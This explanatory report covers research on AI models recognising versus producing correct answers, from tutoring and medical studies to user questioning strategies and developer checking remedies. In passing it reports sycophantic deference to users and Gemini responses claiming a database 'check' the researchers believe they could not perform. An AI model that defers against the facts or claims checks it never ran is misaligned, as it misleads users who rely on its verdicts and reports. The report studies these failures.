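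The human scores aren't a fair benchmark. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) explains that the teachers had looked for moments when the lesson could have gone better, so the test concentrates on the human tutors' missed opportunities. The figures for pushing are probably too low for everyone, because the scoring system found only about 55% of the pushes the teachers had recorded in their notes.

It is also unclear how much the second prompt improved the models' judgement. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 pushed appropriately four times as often. But its moves differed between the two kinds of moment about as much as before, so it may have just started asking most pupils to explain themselves. That would raise its score, since a tutor could both help and push within the three replies and get credit for either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, began to distinguish much more between the two kinds of moment.

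### Students can have the same gap

A student who gets too much help may follow an answer but still be unable to produce it alone. Bastani and colleagues tested for this effect in a trial published in 2025. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 839 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version instructed to withhold direct answers, or without AI. They then took an exam without assistance.

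Students with ordinary GPT-4 did better during practice but scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had practised without AI. The version that withheld answers largely removed this loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating this as a gain, and Asher and colleagues note that students who used this version learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes.

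Apostolakis and colleagues point out that the restricted version also had verified solutions to the problems, so the trial doesn't show that withholding answers prevented the loss. Some of the damage from ordinary GPT-4 may have come from its mistakes. An AI tutor can also improve learning, not just prevent a loss. In a university physics course, one designed around active learning roughly doubled students' learning gains.

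In a survey cited by *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 54% of science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning, and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

Bastani and colleagues' exam measured only production, so it can't show whether the students would have recognised the solutions they failed to write. Results from the fence trial hint that people can follow an explanation without being able to use it. Participants who received a personalised explanation rated their feedback 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, while those who saw only the correct equation rated theirs 4.2. The explanation group also felt slightly better prepared for the test, but the two groups scored 42% and 41% on the practised skills.

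Students, too, may overrate their ability to recognise correct work. Apostolakis and colleagues report that by the end of an engineering course at Boston University, 84.2% of the students surveyed believed they could tell whether a solution written by AI was right. The survey didn't test whether they could. That would take the same kind of experiment as for a model, with students judging correct and wrong solutions to problems they can't solve.

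## How should people ask, and developers build, when the gap is likely?

A user can take advantage of the gap by giving a model candidate answers to check, but this works only if one of the candidates is right. Otherwise the right answer has to come from somewhere else, such as another attempt, a second model or a document.

### Settling a dispute about a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013, and that Alice is right. On games from around that year, GPT 5.4 produces the right score 50% of the time, accepts a correct score 80% of the time and rejects an altered one 88% of the time. If Alice and Bob ask about each of their scores separately, instead of asking for the score, the model may accept only Alice's, only Bob's, both or neither.

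| Alice's correct score | Bob's wrong score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The multiplication assumes that accepting Alice's score doesn't change the model's chance of accepting Bob's. That may be false, since the model might accept almost any score for a game it has learned little about. But however the verdicts are related, the model accepts only Alice's score 80 − 12 = 68 percentage points more often than it accepts only Bob's. Since it accepts only Bob's at most 12% of the time, when it accepts exactly one score, that score is right at least 87% of the time, and 97% of the time if the verdicts are independent.

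These figures apply only when Alice or Bob has the right score. If both are wrong, the model still accepts exactly one of their scores 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21% of the time, and they may believe that score is correct. If one of them is right in only half of disputes, a score that the model singles out is right 75% of the time rather than 97%. Bob's error may also be harder to spot than the altered scores in the test, because he might remember the score of another game between the same teams.

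### An order of questions

Given this dispute, people can start with an open question, which may add an answer nobody has thought of, and then compare the candidate answers using separate checks. Checking against an outside source can reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

| Step | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an open question in a new conversation, and repeat it in another | "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester? Say if you don't know." | Deference to the user's answer, copying, and reading too much into one attempt |
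| Ask about at least two candidates, in the same neutral words | "Did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and the same question about the Stone Roses | Acceptance bias, and deference to a candidate the user seems to favour |
| Use a new conversation for each candidate | No earlier answers in view | Reliance on an earlier mistake |
| Look up the surviving answer | A reliable history of the band | Outdated facts, and errors the model makes consistently |

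People should ask the open question before proposing an answer, because a model may decline an open question it is likely to get wrong, whereas no model that Davidson and colleagues tested declined to judge a proposed answer. Repeating the question can also expose a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Identical answers are weaker evidence that a model knows, since it can give the same wrong answer, such as the Stone Roses, every time.

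Sounding tentative doesn't protect a user from a model's deference. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how 106 models responded to different ways of seeking agreement. Some were more cautious when a user added "right?", but agreed with the same preference stated without it. They also agreed more when the user sounded unsure. Models said yes to some neutral questions more readily than others, so it's safest to use the same sentence for every candidate and compare the verdicts.

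Telling a model not to defer is less reliable than hiding which answer the user favours. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Several instructions to ignore this had little effect on a small Qwen model. Most slightly reduced GPT-4.1's bias towards the user, but "don't be sycophantic" made it biased against the user. *SWAY* (2026) instead had models consider both the user's claim and its opposite before answering, which cut deference to near zero in most tests. The models still responded to factual evidence, though Claude Haiku sometimes overcorrected. A user who can't avoid revealing an opinion could ask the model to consider both that opinion and its opposite before answering.

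The evidence for starting a new conversation is mixed. The models Laban and colleagues tested did much worse when earlier turns preceded the full question, but *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit for checking work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and scored reviews on how many errors they found and how many of the errors they reported were real. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original one. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly lower than the score in a new conversation. Opening a new conversation is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

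The user or a search tool has to actually consult the outside source. Responses from Gemini models often described a "check" of a database before giving a judgement on Davidson and colleagues' figures, although the researchers believe the models had no web access. A source is especially important for facts that change, because a model may accept both the old answer and the new one.

### What developers can add

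A developer can carry out some of these steps for the user. Different remedies supply different things, so the right one depends on whether the model lacks the fact, fails to recall it or fails to recognise it.

| Remedy | What it supplies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | More computation and related facts from the model's memory | The model never stored the fact, or invents facts along the way |
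| Several samples with selection | More candidates and a way to choose among them | No sample is right, or a convincing mistake scores highest |
| A second model | A check by a model with partly different weaknesses | Both models make the same mistake |
| Retrieval of documents | Facts from outside the model | The documents are missing, wrong or hard to choose between |
| An exact checker | A reliable verdict on a well-defined property | No program can check the answer |
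| Abstaining | No new information, but fewer wrong answers | The model is confident and wrong |

### Giving the model time to recall

Thinking can help a model recall facts that it has stored but can't produce immediately. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with factual questions that need no chain of reasoning. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original thinking. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence once helped less, so the model seems to have benefited from the extra computation. But very long filler made the results worse, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

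Most of the benefit of thinking came from related facts that the model recalled along the way. The researchers extracted these facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the model's chance of getting at least one answer right over many attempts.

A model's own thinking can also mislead it. When the thinking contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that preferred attempts whose intermediate facts were all true, and its accuracy improved. However, they checked those facts with a model that could search the web, so the improvement also depended on outside information. A developer with such a tool might do better to look up the answer directly.

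Reasoning models don't always retrieve stored facts well without prompting. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly telling them to think step by step helped them recall facts, although they don't need that instruction for mathematics or programming. Rewarding correct answers to trivia questions during training also improved recall.

### Combining many weak checkers

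If a model sometimes produces the right answer, a developer can collect many attempts and select one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Weaver that does this. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 other models scored them. Some were general models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers.

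A simple average gives a poor checker as much influence as a good one. Weaver instead weights each verdict by how informative it is. If the checkers' errors are independent, the calculation is

odds that the answer is correct = odds before checking × the product, over all checkers, of P(verdict | correct) / P(verdict | wrong)

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, so the odds that an answer is correct are 2 to 3. One checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its acceptance triples the odds. Another accepts 70% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its acceptance raises the odds by only a sixth. If both accept an answer, its chance of being correct rises to 70%, almost entirely because of the better checker.

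Weaver estimates these rates mainly from how often the checkers agree with each other and needs an answer key for only about 1% of the questions. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond and the average across this and three other tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| How the answer was chosen | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
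| Self-verification | 43.1% | 68.2% |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

(The paper gives 66.9% as the average for self-verification, but its four scores average 68.2%.)

Weaver closed most of the gap to perfect selection, whereas self-verification was no better than taking the first answer. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver performed poorly on a harder mathematics test where correct answers were rare. Its calculation also assumes that checkers make errors independently, so two checkers that often agree because they share a bias can both look more accurate than they are.

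Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes 3,300 checks per question, so the researchers trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of the accuracy with a small fraction of the computation, but it learned to check particular kinds of question, so a developer would have to retrain it for new ones.

### Asking a different model

A single second model costs less, and one from another developer is usually better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine kinds of task. Like *Mind the Gap*, it measured how much accuracy improves when a solver keeps only the answers that a checker accepts.

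Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models in other families. They were more likely to accept mistakes from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained very little from a separate self-check, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions but in 1–2% of those by older Llama and Qwen models.

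The gains were also larger for mathematics and logic than for questions that depend on knowledge, where the second model must have learned the fact too.

A self-check can find many errors without significantly improving accuracy. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Only 15% of its rejections led to a successful repair, compared with 43% for a reviewer from another model family, and only the outside reviewer significantly improved accuracy. The self-reviews did little damage because the model gave the same correct answer again after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections.

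Models from different developers may share the same weakness, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 both accepted the same altered basketball score 17.2% of the time, more than twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. For the share index, where both models were much more accurate, the rate was only 3%, but that was still over three times the expected rate.

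### Retrieval and exact checkers

Retrieval gives the model documents before it answers, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. It is the most direct remedy when the model never stored a fact or the fact has since changed. Davidson and colleagues didn't test retrieval, but they point out that the model still has to recognise which document is right, and that models now write a growing share of the material online. A search may therefore return text that contains another model's mistake.

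If a program can check answers exactly, the model doesn't need to recognise the correct one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70B version on mathematics tests if a correct answer is selected whenever one appears among its samples. Proof checkers and ordinary code can do this checking, but not for isolated facts.

A developer can save an expensive but reliable check for doubtful answers. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) describe a system that combines small models' scores for each answer with the number of the solver's other answers that agree. It accepts high-scoring answers, rejects low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a stronger checker. It also sends the checker a few randomly chosen clear cases to detect when a small model has started scoring wrong answers too highly.

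On problems from MATH, a system built around one small checker let through 76.6% of the wrong answers, and one built around a slightly larger checker let through 58.5%. The new system switched between the two and let through 16.5%, within its target of at most 20%, while using the larger checker for about a fifth of the answers. These figures rely on GPT-4o to judge which answers were wrong, and it can be mistaken. The logic and algebra tests used a program to judge the answers instead, and the new system let through 18.4% and 13.8% of the wrong ones, respectively.

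### Rewarding a model for not guessing

If none of these remedies provides a reliable answer, the model should say it doesn't know. But Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. On those nine, a model with even a 1% chance of being right will score better on average by guessing, so developers who train models to do well on them encourage guessing.

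The researchers propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose an average of 1 point by answering, so it should decline.

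Guessing is especially risky for facts that seldom appear in training data. Kalai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Later training can teach the model to decline such questions. Search helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing.

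A model needs some way to detect doubtful answers if it is to decline at the right time. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested whether asking the model to check its answer in a second request would help. The check helped several models decide when to abstain on science questions, but much of this advantage disappeared when it was compared with a simpler score based on the probability the model had given its answer. On other questions the check was unreliable, possibly because some false answers sounded fluent and showed no sign of error. A developer would have to test such a check on the kinds of question that users ask.

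### Do experts get more from the same assistant?

An expert can supply better candidate answers, which makes the model's verdicts more useful. Suppose a basketball historian's recollection of a score is right 70% of the time and a casual fan's is right 10% of the time. Each asks GPT 5.4 a neutral question, and it accepts the score. Based on its rates for games from around 2013, the historian's score has a 94% chance of being right, compared with 43% for the fan's. This calculation assumes the model is equally accurate for both. The historian's advantage may be smaller in practice, because an expert's mistakes tend to be more plausible and harder for the model to reject.

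An expert can give the model the relevant details and reject its bad suggestions. A user without that expertise has to recognise the right answer among the model's suggestions, and may have the same trouble as a model choosing among its own samples.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in Britain that used ten everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

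| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answered alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned it in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the comparison group, who used their usual sources. Participants with the models chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the comparison group, whereas the models alone averaged 56.3%.

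On average, relevant conditions came up about 26 percentage points less often in the conversations than when the models had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never supplied any more symptoms. Some people also asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which directed the model to one possible explanation. These are good reasons to start with an open question and a full description.

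Scores fell by at least another 34 points between the model's suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than a random pick from the model's suggestions. Two participants seem to have trusted the model because it sounded human, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

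Better technology alone may not solve this. Command R+ searched the web before answering, yet its users did no better than users of the other models, though it also differed from those models in many other ways. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult, so a developer who tests a medical assistant only on simulated users could miss its most serious problem. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms.

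The study fits the idea that users need to supply good information and recognise good suggestions, but it doesn't show that experts do better, because it didn't compare doctors with the public. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Doctors can presumably describe symptoms well, so they more likely rejected correct suggestions or never asked for them. To test whether experts do better, researchers could give doctors and members of the public the same scenarios and assistant, then record whether the user or the assistant first proposed each condition and how often each group accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones.
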